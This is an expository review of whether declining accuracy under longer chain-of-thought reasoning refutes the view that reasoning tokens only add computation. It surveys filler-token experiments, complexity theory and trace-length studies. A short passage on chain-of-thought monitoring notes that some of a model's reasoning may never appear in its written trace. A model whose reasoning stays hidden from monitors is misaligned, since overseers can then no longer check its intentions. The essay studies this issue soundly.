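# Does falling accuracy under longer reasoning refute the view that reasoning tokens only add computation?

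## The argument from falling accuracy and the accounts it targets

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Since about 2022, developers have increasingly had these models write out some working first. The text a model writes before its final answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it usually improves accuracy. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen-4B model scored 77.1% with its reasoning mode on and 53.0% with it off, and it used about 4.5 times as many tokens with the mode on.

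Researchers disagree about why reasoning tokens improve answers. On the added-computation account, they help because each token brings more processing, whatever its content. The content account instead attributes the improvement to the facts, intermediate results and checks in the trace. The dispute dates back to the start of chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) listed as an advantage of written steps that a model can spend more computation on problems that need more steps. To test whether computation was the whole explanation, they also prompted models to replace the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation the problem called for. The models did about as well as they did with no reasoning.

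More recent evidence shows that accuracy sometimes falls as reasoning gets longer. Some people infer that the content of the reasoning must matter, since extra computation alone should help or at worst do nothing. Whether this follows depends on what "computation" and "content" mean, and each can mean more than one thing.

### How a longer trace adds computation

A forward pass is one run of the network, and it yields one new token. The network is a stack of layers, the same number on every pass, so a single pass can carry out only so many steps in sequence. To get the next token, the system appends the new token to the text and runs the network again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

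S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k),

where S_0 is the user's question, S_k is the text after k passes, M is the network and ⊕ means "append". Nothing carries over from pass to pass except the text. (Software does store intermediate results to save time, but a fresh run on the same text would reproduce them.) Levy and colleagues compare the model's situation to that of a person alone with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word in each interval.

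Within a pass, the network computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token at every layer. Attention lets the calculation at one token draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, with more weight on some than on others. Even meaningless text therefore adds computation. If a model answers after 500 dots, the network has computed 500 extra vectors at each layer, and the pass that produces the answer can draw on all of them. Some of those vectors could hold partial results, although a reader sees only dots. Levy and colleagues note that each extra token adds a small, fixed amount of capacity, regardless of its content.

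Tokens that the model chooses based on its own earlier results also add sequential computation. When one pass writes down a result, the next pass can take it in at the bottom layer and build on it. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) says that writing one token lets an intermediate result survive into the next pass. A run of such passes can carry out far more steps in sequence than the network has layers. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe the difference as one of width and depth. Dots fixed in advance give the network more room to work in parallel, while only tokens that build on one another lengthen the sequence of steps. How much sequential computation a token contributes therefore depends on which token it is, so a defender of the added-computation account who means sequential computation has already conceded that the choice of token matters.

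### Number, identity and meaning

A model's answer could depend on how many tokens its trace has, which tokens they are, and what they mean to a reader.

Levy and colleagues distinguish the last two with an example in which the identity of the stored symbols matters but their ordinary meaning does not. The Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can compute each from the ones before it. If the program adds 10 to every number before storing it and subtracts 10 after reading it back, the stored sequence is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. None of these is the correct Catalan number for its position, but the program works as well as before. If the stored 24 is changed to 23, however, the next number comes out wrong.

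He and colleagues separated the number of reasoning tokens from their identity in four open reasoning models. They let each model finish its trace, altered the trace, and then forced an immediate answer. Replacing the trace with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Shuffling the tokens, which keeps every token and changes only the order, lowered accuracy as much as deleting the trace. Shuffling whole sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. But these experiments tested how a model gets its answer from a finished trace, and after a sentence shuffle it need only find the sentence that states the answer. They do not settle what each sentence contributed while the model was still working.

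Evidence that separates the effect of which tokens a trace contains from the effect of what they mean comes mostly from training experiments. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using the recorded steps of a standard search algorithm as reasoning traces. They trained other models on traces swapped between mazes, so that each trace described a search through a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Based on such results, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest that a trace may be an addition to the prompt that raises the chance of a correct answer and need not be intelligible to anyone. On that view, a trace helps because of which tokens it contains, and their meaning is incidental. However,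 swapping traces during training changes what the model learns, so it is a different test from swapping a trace in a trained model.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) offers a middle position, attributing the benefit to intermediate values in the trace and giving little weight to their form. The content account therefore needs to specify whether the benefit depends on which tokens appear or on what they mean, because falling accuracy would bear on the two claims quite differently.

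### Three versions of the added-computation account

The weakest version of the view is that more tokens increase a model's capacity to compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) supports this in theory. It shows that a transformer, the standard design of language model, gains power on sequential problems when the length of its trace grows in proportion to the input, while a much shorter trace adds little. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer that solved a hard number-matching task perfectly with dots as filler tokens and failed without them. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the large model Kimi K2 improved from 27.3% to 35.6% on sums of two recalled facts when 50 counting tokens stood between question and answer. But a model won't necessarily use the added capacity. Pfau and colleagues could get their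 models to use the dots only with specific, dense training.

A much stronger version holds that replacing the reasoning tokens with any others of equal length would change nothing. *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) gave this some support. It found that longer worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy even when they added no information, and that incorrect examples could still help if they were long enough. But Wang and Reid (2026) point out in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* that changing the examples also changes what the model goes on to write, so the experiment never held the model's own trace fixed. The filler swaps of He and colleagues test this version directly, and their results are enough to reject it without any evidence of falling accuracy. On a task of multiplying long strings of symbols, their small transformers scored 100%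 with their traces and about 1 in 60 with filler, which is no better than guessing.

Another version of the view is gains-only, meaning that it uses computation to explain the benefits of reasoning but doesn't cover the harms. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that extra computation might be the source of the performance boost. They found no boost from filler dots in the model they tested. Their hypothesis could be false for that reason, but cases where reasoning lowers accuracy don't test it, because it is only about gains.

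### The argument and its curves

With those distinctions in place, the argument from falling accuracy goes as follows.

1. If reasoning tokens affect the answer only by adding computation, then accuracy rises or levels off as reasoning gets longer.
2. On some tasks, accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer.
3. So reasoning tokens do not affect the answer only by adding computation, and their content matters.

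The word "only" in step 1 makes the inert-content version the natural target. The capacity version implies nothing about how a model will use its capacity, and the gains-only version doesn't cover falls in accuracy. The conclusion also goes slightly beyond what steps 1 and 2 support. Together they imply that something besides added computation is involved, but content is one of several candidates, because a longer trace differs from a shorter one in more than its content and computation.

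Step 1 is compatible both with accuracy that rises as reasoning tokens increase and with accuracy that levels off. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, using roughly 2.5 times the tokens. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that accuracy jumped when reasoning was switched on, then stayed nearly flat as reasoning increased. Some plateaus are less informative than they look. At the medium setting, the models in that study used only 7% to 20% of their reasoning budget, the most reasoning they were allowed, so a bigger budget could hardly have changed much.

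It is not compatible with a curve that rises and then falls (an inverted U), or with one that falls throughout. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports an inverted U for OpenAI's o3 on one task, and a drop for Claude Opus 4 from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% on counting questions padded with irrelevant mathematics. The paper uses "inverse scaling" to mean that accuracy falls as a resource, here reasoning length, increases. The two shapes can be hard to tell apart, since an experiment whose shortest traces are already past the peak will record only the decline. Earlier models also showed such drops. Lanham and colleagues saw accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, fall from 71% without reasoning to 66% with it.

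### What the first step takes for granted

The claim that reasoning tokens help by adding computation does not by itself imply anything about how accuracy changes with reasoning length. To predict that accuracy rises or levels off, one has to assume free disposal, meaning that a model can ignore extra computation without losing accuracy. One also has to make the easily overlooked assumption that nothing but the amount of computation changes as reasoning gets longer.

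Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show how measured accuracy can fall without any answer changing. In their example, four traces are in progress, and three would give the right answer if stopped now, so accuracy is 75%. Two of the correct traces then finish. Only one of the two still running is right, so accuracy among running traces drops to 50%. Sorting finished traces by length can also mislead, because models tend to write more on attempts that are going badly. For Qwen3-4B, Wang and Reid found a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy, which shrank to about zero when they compared only traces that followed the same plan on the same question. Both patterns are consistent with step 2 as a description of a graph, but they undermine the use of that graph to show what more reasoning does to a given answer.

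Another argument against the computation account makes a similar assumption. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), an OpenAI open-weight model played a game with two phases, gathering evidence and drawing a conclusion. With high reasoning effort, it used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per round in the first phase and 2,000 to 5,000 in the second, yet its losses fell by only 3.0 percentage points in the first and by 10.9 in the second. The paper considers this hard to reconcile with a pure computation account, on which the phase with more tokens should improve most. That prediction assumes that a token brings the same improvement in both phases. If gathering evidence benefits less from extra processing, a pure computation account is consistent with these figures.

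The most direct evidence against step 1 comes from text without meaningful content. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, accuracy on two of their eight tests dropped as the number of dots increased. They suggest that long rows of dots may have been unlike anything in the model's training. The drops were small, and the model dates from 2023, but longer text still lowered accuracy even though it contained nothing about the question. One such case is enough to show that a fall in accuracy is not by itself evidence that the meaning of the reasoning caused it.

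Defenders of the added-computation account have three replies of this kind. The first is that noise accumulates, since each further step is another chance for a random error, and so long traces go wrong more often. The second is context dilution, in which the model attends less to relevant text as other text builds up around it. The third is training mismatch, in which models do worse at long lengths because they were not trained on them.

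### Harms are not gains

Even if all three replies fail and the content of long traces does lower accuracy, it would not follow that content produces the benefit of reasoning.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly without reasoning. The added computation alone would raise its score to 70 with 1,000 reasoning tokens and to 72 with 4,000. The content of the trace has no effect at 1,000 tokens, but by 4,000 it has drifted into irrelevant matters, and the model loses 10 correct answers as a result. The measured scores are therefore 50, 70 and 62, an inverted U. Computation produced the entire gain, and content produced the entire loss. The same three scores would also appear if useful intermediate results had produced the rise and computation had contributed nothing. We therefore cannot tell the two cases apart from a curve of accuracy against length, however steeply it falls.

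Even at full strength, then, the argument does not refute the gains-only version. Refuting that version requires changing the content of the reasoning while keeping its length fixed, in cases where reasoning helps. Wang and Reid did something close to this. They padded concise traces with fluent text that contained no reasoning until the traces were as long as detailed ones, and accuracy stayed near that of the concise traces. This is evidence about gains, and it counts against an account based purely on length. But they caution that different token sequences might also enable different computations, and that behavioural experiments may not be able to separate that possibility from the effect of useful content.

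### Whether the written deliberation guides the answer

People read reasoning traces to learn why a model gave its answer, and some hope to catch dangerous intentions there before the model acts on them. If a trace helped only by being long, reading it for these purposes would be pointless. The trace seems to matter more on some tasks than others. Lanham and colleagues cut traces short at various points and asked for an answer. The full reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three of their eight tests, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

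*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason for optimism about hard problems. A long enough sequence of reasoning steps has to go through the written trace, because there is no other route from one forward pass to the next, so some of the reasoning must appear there. The paper adds that other relevant reasoning may never appear there.

If a reasoning trace leads a model away from a correct answer, that is partly good news for someone who wants to monitor models, because it means that the text affects the answer. But the program that stores 24 for 14 also depends on its text, and anyone who took its numbers at face value would misunderstand every step. The answer can therefore depend on which tokens appear in the trace even when a reader misunderstands the reasoning, and a drop in accuracy is not enough to tell whether the words caused the error through their apparent meaning.

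## What theory predicts when a model is given more computation

Step 1 of the argument is that accuracy rises or levels off as a model does more computation. In complexity theory, which studies what a computing device can solve within limits on time, memory or size, researchers have proved that transformers can solve more problems when they have more tokens to work with. But those proofs concern what some network could do with extra tokens, while step 1 is about what a particular trained network does with them. Deriving step 1 from the proofs requires the assumption of free disposal, and there are reasons to doubt that language models satisfy it.

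### Serial steps from written tokens

Suppose five numbered cups stand in a row, and the task is to work out where each cup ends up after a list of n shuffles. The obvious method is to apply the shuffles one after another, so the number of sequential steps grows with n. A transformer that answers immediately has the same number of layers however long the list is.

Theorists describe this limit using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates. The number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. Roughly speaking, many processors working in parallel could solve such a problem in a fixed number of rounds. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that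 the cup problem is not in TC⁰.

Writing intermediate tokens removes this limit. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a fixed-depth transformer writing T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, as long as the length of its internal vectors grows slowly with the length of the input. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Theorists believe three of these, including the cup problem, are serial. On those three, models without written steps needed many layers or failed, while fairly shallow models with written steps succeeded.

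*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, puts the same idea in terms of running time. With t written tokens, a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If the number of tokens may grow as any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable budget of r(n) tokens, with r(n) at least n, and any ε > 0, some problem can be solved with r(n)^(1+ε) tokens but not with r(n), so even raising the budget from n to n^1.01 tokens makes new problems solvable.

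These theorems are about added computation, and Li and colleagues present theirs that way. They start from reports that even incorrect worked examples improve answers, and suggest that chain of thought's form matters because it allows more serial computation. But the tokens in such proofs are not interchangeable. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that in the usual construction, the generated tokens record the machine's state and memory contents, and the transformer uses that record to carry out each step of the machine's computation. For the cups, each token or group of tokens would record the current arrangement, and a wrong entry would make the later ones wrong, as in the Catalan program.

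### Parallel work from filler

Blank filler tokens add a different kind of computation. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many filler tokens after its input can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Earlier work had shown that such transformers could solve only problems in TC⁰, but not that they could solve all of them.

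The proof gives each blank token one case to check. If a problem requires checking every combination of k positions in an input of length n, the construction uses n^k blanks, one per combination. All the checks run at once, and attention then gathers the results. A looped network, which runs the same layers repeatedly, adds depth instead of width. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that such results hold across attention types and model sizes, although the class of solvable problems shrinks if numerical precision stays fixed as inputs grow. If the conjecture about the cups is right, no polynomial number of dots will let a fixed-depth transformer solve that problem for lists of every length.

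The number-matching task that Pfau and colleagues used, called 3SUM, suits filler well because no dot needs another dot's result. Each input is a short string of digits, and the question is whether any three inputs add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because their first digits sum to 10 and so do their second digits. One dot can add a pair of inputs, and in the next layer the same dot can check whether a third input completes the match. The answer token then only has to check whether any dot found a match.

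Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 34 million parameters on this task. With 6 inputs, the network could learn the task with or without dots. With 12 inputs, it scored 100% with dots and 66% without, which they describe as near-random. This shows that tokens with no relevant content can improve answers, at least when the problem splits into independent checks and the network is trained to use the tokens.

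### From a possible network to a trained one

Each of these theorems shows that, for a certain number of tokens, some setting of the weights solves the problem. Weights that work for one budget may not work for another. Le and colleagues define their classes as the problems that some transformer can decide using *at most* a certain number of steps, so any problem solvable within a smaller budget also counts as solvable within a larger one. There is no similar guarantee that a trained model, whose weights are fixed, will still solve a problem when a user makes it write 8,000 tokens instead of 2,000.

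The theorems also concern solving a problem correctly on every input of every length. Benchmark accuracy is an average over a few hundred questions, and a model can score 90% on a task without having a general method for solving it. A proof that longer traces let a model solve more kinds of problems therefore does not imply any particular change in benchmark accuracy.

Pfau and colleagues' training experiments show that a network may not learn to use extra computation even when it could solve the task with it. Networks that saw only dots during training stayed at about 71% accuracy, no better than networks that answered immediately, although weights that solve the task exist. Other networks trained on a mixture of dots and traces in which each step depended on the one before, and eight of the nine runs failed to transfer what they learned to the dots. Larger language models also vary in whether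 filler helps them.

Pfau and colleagues report that accuracy rises steadily with the number of dots, reaching 98% with 60% of the full number. To measure this, they froze most of a trained network and retrained its last attention layer separately for each number of dots. The result is good evidence that the dots hold useful partial results. But each accuracy figure comes from a slightly different network, so the result does not show that a fixed network improves as dots are added.

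A theory of trained networks has to account for training. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) does this for a simplified setting, in which it proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches a particular solution. The effect of test-time computation on that solution's error depends on context length and task structure, among other things.

### Free disposal

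The missing premise can be stated precisely. Let P(t) be the set of procedures that a system can carry out within t steps, and let A*(t) be the accuracy of the best of them. Suppose that the system can take any t-step procedure, run it within t + 1 steps and get the same answer. Then P(t+1) contains everything in P(t), and so

A*(t+1) ≥ A*(t),

because the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. A system can meet this condition by ignoring the extra step, or by stopping after step t and keeping its answer.

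This applies only to the best available procedure. Actual accuracy behaves the same way only if the system ignores the extra steps or stops whenever continuing would do more harm than good. A student given ten extra minutes in an exam can stop writing at any time, so the extra time cannot lower the best mark they could get, but they may still use it to change right answers to wrong ones and end up with a lower mark.

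An anytime algorithm can be interrupted at any moment and still return a usable answer. Computer scientists design some of these algorithms so that the quality of the answer never decreases with time. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) calls this "monotonic improvement". Designers have to take care to achieve it. In the search method of *Anytime Marginal MAP Inference* (2012), refining an approximation can in principle produce a worse solution than the cruder version did, so the method enlarges the set of candidates gradually instead of building a new one.

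Free disposal explains why accuracy should not fall, and a separate result explains why it should level off. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) treats long reasoning and repeated sampling as ways of processing what a fixed model already contains. It proves that neither can add information about the correct answer that the model lacks. A model that never learned where someone was born cannot work it out by thinking for longer, unless it knows something else that bears on the question. This result limits how high accuracy can rise, but it does not rule out a fall.

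### Whether a trained transformer can ignore or keep

A transformer has to be designed to ignore tokens. For their proof, Le and colleagues needed a transformer that would treat a padded input exactly as an existing transformer treated the unpadded one. They point out that the existing transformer would not work unchanged, because its later steps would also attend to the padding, which would alter its output in ways they could not control. Their replacement blocks attention to the padding and has five extra layers for this and related jobs.

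Merrill and Sabharwal's proof about padding uses an idealised form of attention that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. Real transformers normally use a function called softmax, which turns a score for each token into a share of attention. Token i, with score sᵢ, receives

exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

which is always more than zero. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if the gap between the highest and lowest scores never exceeds some number δ, no token's share can exceed exp(δ)/n when there are n tokens. Every share therefore shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

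How much this matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.82 across attention heads, the units that each compute their own set of shares. In the most favourable case, where one relevant token has the top score and all the others have the bottom score, a gap of 5.82 would give the relevant token 77% of the attention among 100 tokens, 25% among 1,000 and 3% among 10,000. But the largest gap they measured was 32.74, and a head with that gap could give the relevant token practically all of its attention at any of these lengths. A typical head therefore must spread most of its attention over irrelevant tokens when there are thousands of them, though a few heads may give them almost none. A smaller share of attention need not change the answer, so the theorem gives a reason to doubt free disposal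 but does not show that accuracy must fall.

These models seem to have less trouble keeping an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined traces from eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and marked each point where a trace reached a candidate answer. More than 90% of the time, the next candidate was the same as the one before. The text after the first candidate took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. On average, then, the models behaved much as free disposal requires. But they could also decide when to stop, which a model cannot do when an experimenter forces it to continue.

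Individual traces are less orderly. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) cut the traces of a small DeepSeek model roughly every 1,000 tokens and sampled 100 answers at each cut. In traces that ended correctly, the share of right answers mostly rose, though occasionally a stretch of reasoning lowered it. In traces that ended wrongly, the share fluctuated but stayed low. Sorting by outcome makes the first group look steadier than reasoning in general, because a trace that ends correctly has to finish with a high share of right answers.

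### A model in which steps correct and spoil

A simple calculation shows what happens without free disposal. The following system is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. At each step, it corrects a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability b. These probabilities stay the same whatever the tokens say, so the tokens might as well be dots. If a(t) is the accuracy after t steps, then

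a(t+1) = a(t)(1 − b) + (1 − a(t))r.

Accuracy stops changing when the answers lost, a(t)b, equal the answers gained, (1 − a(t))r. That happens at a(t) = r/(r + b). Subtracting this limit from both sides of the equation shows that the distance to it shrinks by a factor of 1 − r − b at every step:

a(t) = r/(r+b) + (1 − r − b)^t × (a(0) − r/(r+b)).

With r = 0.10 and b = 0.02, the limit is 83.3%, and each step removes 12% of the remaining distance to that limit. The table compares this system with one that never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

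| Steps | Start at 50%, b = 0.02 | Start at 95%, b = 0.02 | Start at 50%, b = 0 | Start at 95%, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 95.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 54.0% | 93.6% | 55.0% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 65.7% | 89.5% | 70.5% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 74.0% | 86.6% | 82.6% | 98.3% |
| Limit | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy in the second column of results falls even though a step is five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because a system that starts at 95% has few wrong answers to correct. Out of 1,000 questions, the first step corrects 5 of the 50 wrong answers and spoils 19 of the 950 right ones. The same probabilities raise accuracy on a task where the system starts at 50%.

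When b is zero, the system keeps every right answer it reaches, so accuracy can only rise. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) describes a basic version of this case, in which each further block of computation solves a still unsolved problem with probability q. The chance of success after K blocks is then 1 − (1 − q)^K, which rises quickly and then flattens. Step 1 predicts this curve, which depends on b being zero.

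In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the equation with both probabilities for models that repeatedly revise their own answers, and found that it closely matched measured accuracy over five rounds. Llama3-8B reached the same final accuracy wherever they set its starting accuracy between 0% and 100%. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell round by round towards its limit. When they used an outside check to let the model keep every correct answer, accuracy rose towards 100%.

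However, the experiments by Yang and colleagues do not rule out that the changes depend on content, since the models read their previous answer in every round and the wording of the prompt affected the result. The equation only counts right and wrong answers, so it holds whether the changes come from dots, random slips or bad arguments. Yang and colleagues also leave open whether it applies to a single long chain of thought. Their models saw only the latest answer in each round, which helps keep the probabilities constant, whereas a model in the middle of a long trace can see all of its earlier text. The probabilities could then change, as in models of compounding error, where one mistake makes later ones more likely.

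### What an inverted U requires

If r and b are constant and sum to less than 1, accuracy moves towards r/(r + b) without changing direction. It rises when a(t) is below that limit and falls when a(t) is above it. For accuracy to rise and then fall, the limit must start above the current accuracy and later drop below it, which requires r to fall or b to rise.

Accuracy can fall even if the spoiling rate stays constant. If the system that starts at 50% reaches 74% after ten steps, and r then drops from 0.10 to 0.02 because few correctable errors remain, the limit becomes 50% and accuracy falls to 66% after another ten steps. This change in r depends only on how many steps the system has taken, so it could happen even if every token were a dot.

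An inverted U can appear even when each question's probabilities stay constant from step to step. Suppose that half of the questions are hard. The system starts at 20% accuracy on these, and at each step it corrects wrong answers with probability 0.20 and never spoils a right one. On the easy half it starts at 95%, spoils right answers with probability 0.02 per step and never corrects a wrong one. Overall accuracy is 57.5% at the start, 84.5% after 10 steps and 71.2% after 40. Accuracy only rises on the hard half and only falls on the easy half, but the average rises and then falls because the gains come quickly and run out while the losses continue.

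Zhou, Ling and colleagues found a mild version of this shape in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), which tested a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 60 competition problems. They controlled reasoning length by cutting the reasoning off or by adding the word "Wait" where the model would have stopped. Accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On another set of problems, the best length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and 7,500 for the hardest, so an average over both would combine curves that peak at different lengths.

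Zhou and colleagues also counted how often answers changed, and report that changes from right to wrong overtook changes from wrong to right at about 7,000 tokens. An inverted U would involve such a reversal, but the counts are inconsistent with how the paper describes them. By its description, each count covers all changes from a given length up to 16,000 tokens, so it should shrink as the starting length rises. Instead, the count of right-to-wrong changes grows from 31 to 83. Accuracy also kept rising well past 7,000 tokens, when more answers were supposedly being lost than gained. The accuracy curve is safer evidence, and it falls by less than one percentage point.

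### Which versions predict steady gains

The capacity, gains-only and inert-content versions all allow accuracy to fall. The inert-content version holds that any tokens would do as well as the ones in the trace, which implies only that accuracy depends on the question and the number of tokens. Accuracy could rise with that number, fall with it, or do one and then the other. The system whose accuracy goes from 95% to 87% in ten steps satisfies the inert-content version.

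Step 1 follows only from a stronger combination of claims: the content of the tokens is inert, the model can set aside computation it does not need (free disposal), and it does so whenever using that computation would lower accuracy. These claims do not fit together especially well, because if the wording of the trace makes no difference, a model cannot protect a correct answer by writing it down and would have to recover it from the vectors it computed along the way. If longer reasoning lowers accuracy, at least one of these claims must be false, and someone who believes that content is inert can keep that belief by giving up free disposal.

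## Long and short traces that models write of their own accord

The easiest way to look for falling accuracy is to leave the length of a model's traces uncontrolled and then sort them by length. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) did this on MATH-500, splitting each model's traces into ten equal groups from shortest to longest. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, got 93.3% right in the third and fourth groups, but only 62.2% in the ninth and 44.4% in the tenth. R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on R1's output, peaked at 91.1% and fell to 24.4% in the tenth group. Accuracy for both models followed an inverted U, rising and then falling as traces got longer. For two other open models, QwQ and Qwen3, accuracy was about the same at every length.

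These groups mix easy questions with hard ones. Models tend to write more on hard questions and to get more of them wrong, so accuracy could fall with length even if every extra token helped. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) found that a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2,907 tokens on competition problems when it was right and 6,521 when it was wrong. To control for differences between questions, several research groups have sampled a model repeatedly on the same question. The traces vary in length because models choose each token partly at random.

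### Several attempts at one question

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 traces per question from each of four open reasoning models. The questions came from three mathematics competitions and from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each question they scored the shortest trace, the longest trace and a random one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

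| Model | Maths, shortest | Maths, random | Maths, longest | Science, shortest | Science, random | Science, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

The longest trace did worse than a random one for every model on every test. Hassid and colleagues report a gap of 5.4 to 18.8 points, although their mathematics scores for R1-670B give 19.3. Each competition has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes its score by 3.3 points, but chance is unlikely to make the longest trace worse in all 16 comparisons. The researchers excluded traces that reached the 32,768-token limit before finishing, so unfinished traces do not explain the gap. The shortest trace had a less consistent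 advantage over a random one, and R1-670B did slightly worse with it on the science questions.

Very short traces can also do badly. Su and colleagues drew ten traces per question from two small models on two sets of mathematics problems. In three of the four combinations of model and problem set, accuracy was highest for the second- or fourth-shortest trace. The decline in accuracy for longer traces is harder to interpret because they stopped every trace at about 8,000 tokens. Wrong answers to the competition problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many of the longest traces were probably cut off before reaching an answer.

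*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions that the model sometimes solved. On easy questions, accuracy stayed high at almost every length, dropping slightly for very long traces, and on the hardest questions it stayed low throughout. This pattern is partly a matter of arithmetic, since a model that always gets a question right must be equally accurate at every length. On questions in between, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct traces and fell as traces got shorter or longer. But the paper measured each trace's length relative to the correct traces for the same question. This favours a peak in the middle, because correct traces necessarily cluster around their own average length, while wrong ones may not.

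### Getting stuck as a common cause

A model attempting the same question twice may find a good approach at once the first time and finish quickly. The second time it may start badly, reach a contradiction and switch approaches, perhaps without ever recovering. Getting stuck lengthens the trace and makes the answer more likely to be wrong, so long traces would end in wrong answers more often even if the extra reasoning helped.

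Comparing the accuracy of long and short traces can be misleading, as an invented example shows. A model attempts one question 100 times. In 70 attempts it finds a good approach, finishes within 3,000 tokens and is right 63 times. In the other 30 it gets stuck, continues to 9,000 tokens and is right 12 times. If it had to answer those 30 at 3,000 tokens, it would be right only 3 times. The long traces are 40% correct and the short ones 90%, even though the additional 6,000 tokens quadrupled the number of right answers among the attempts that used them. Stopping every attempt at 3,000 tokens would have lowered overall accuracy from 75% to 66%.

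*How Much Thinking is Enough?* interprets its own curves in this way. An unusually long trace from DeepSeek-R1 signals that the model is struggling, but QwQ and Qwen3 routinely write very long traces, so length reveals little about whether they are struggling. That would explain why their curves are flat. The explanation is post hoc, and the study's groups also differ in question difficulty, but it accounts for the difference between the models without supposing that R1's extra tokens did any damage.

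Hassid and colleagues recommend running several attempts at once and using those that finish first. This works whether length causes errors or merely accompanies them, so the distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants better answers. But the second step of the argument from falling accuracy has to mean that further reasoning lowers accuracy, and comparing a model's long traces with its short ones cannot establish this. The same caution applies to the natural-length traces that Gema and colleagues collected on tasks with distractors.

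### Pairs of traces with the same plan

Wang and Reid tried to remove this common cause by comparing only traces that use the same approach. For example, one way to find how many three-digit numbers contain a repeated digit is to count the 648 numbers without a repeat and subtract them from 900. Another is to count the numbers with repeats directly, case by case. Wang and Reid would compare a short trace with a long one if both used subtraction, even if the long one also restated the question and checked the 648. They would not compare a trace that used subtraction with one that counted cases.

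They tested 25 models on the MATH-500 problems, and about half of the models also on a set of school mathematics problems. For each question, they sampled many traces from the model and formed pairs in which one trace was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. They did not edit the traces. A separate language model then judged whether the two traces in each pair followed the same plan. They masked the numbers in the traces, so the judge had to compare the steps rather than the results.

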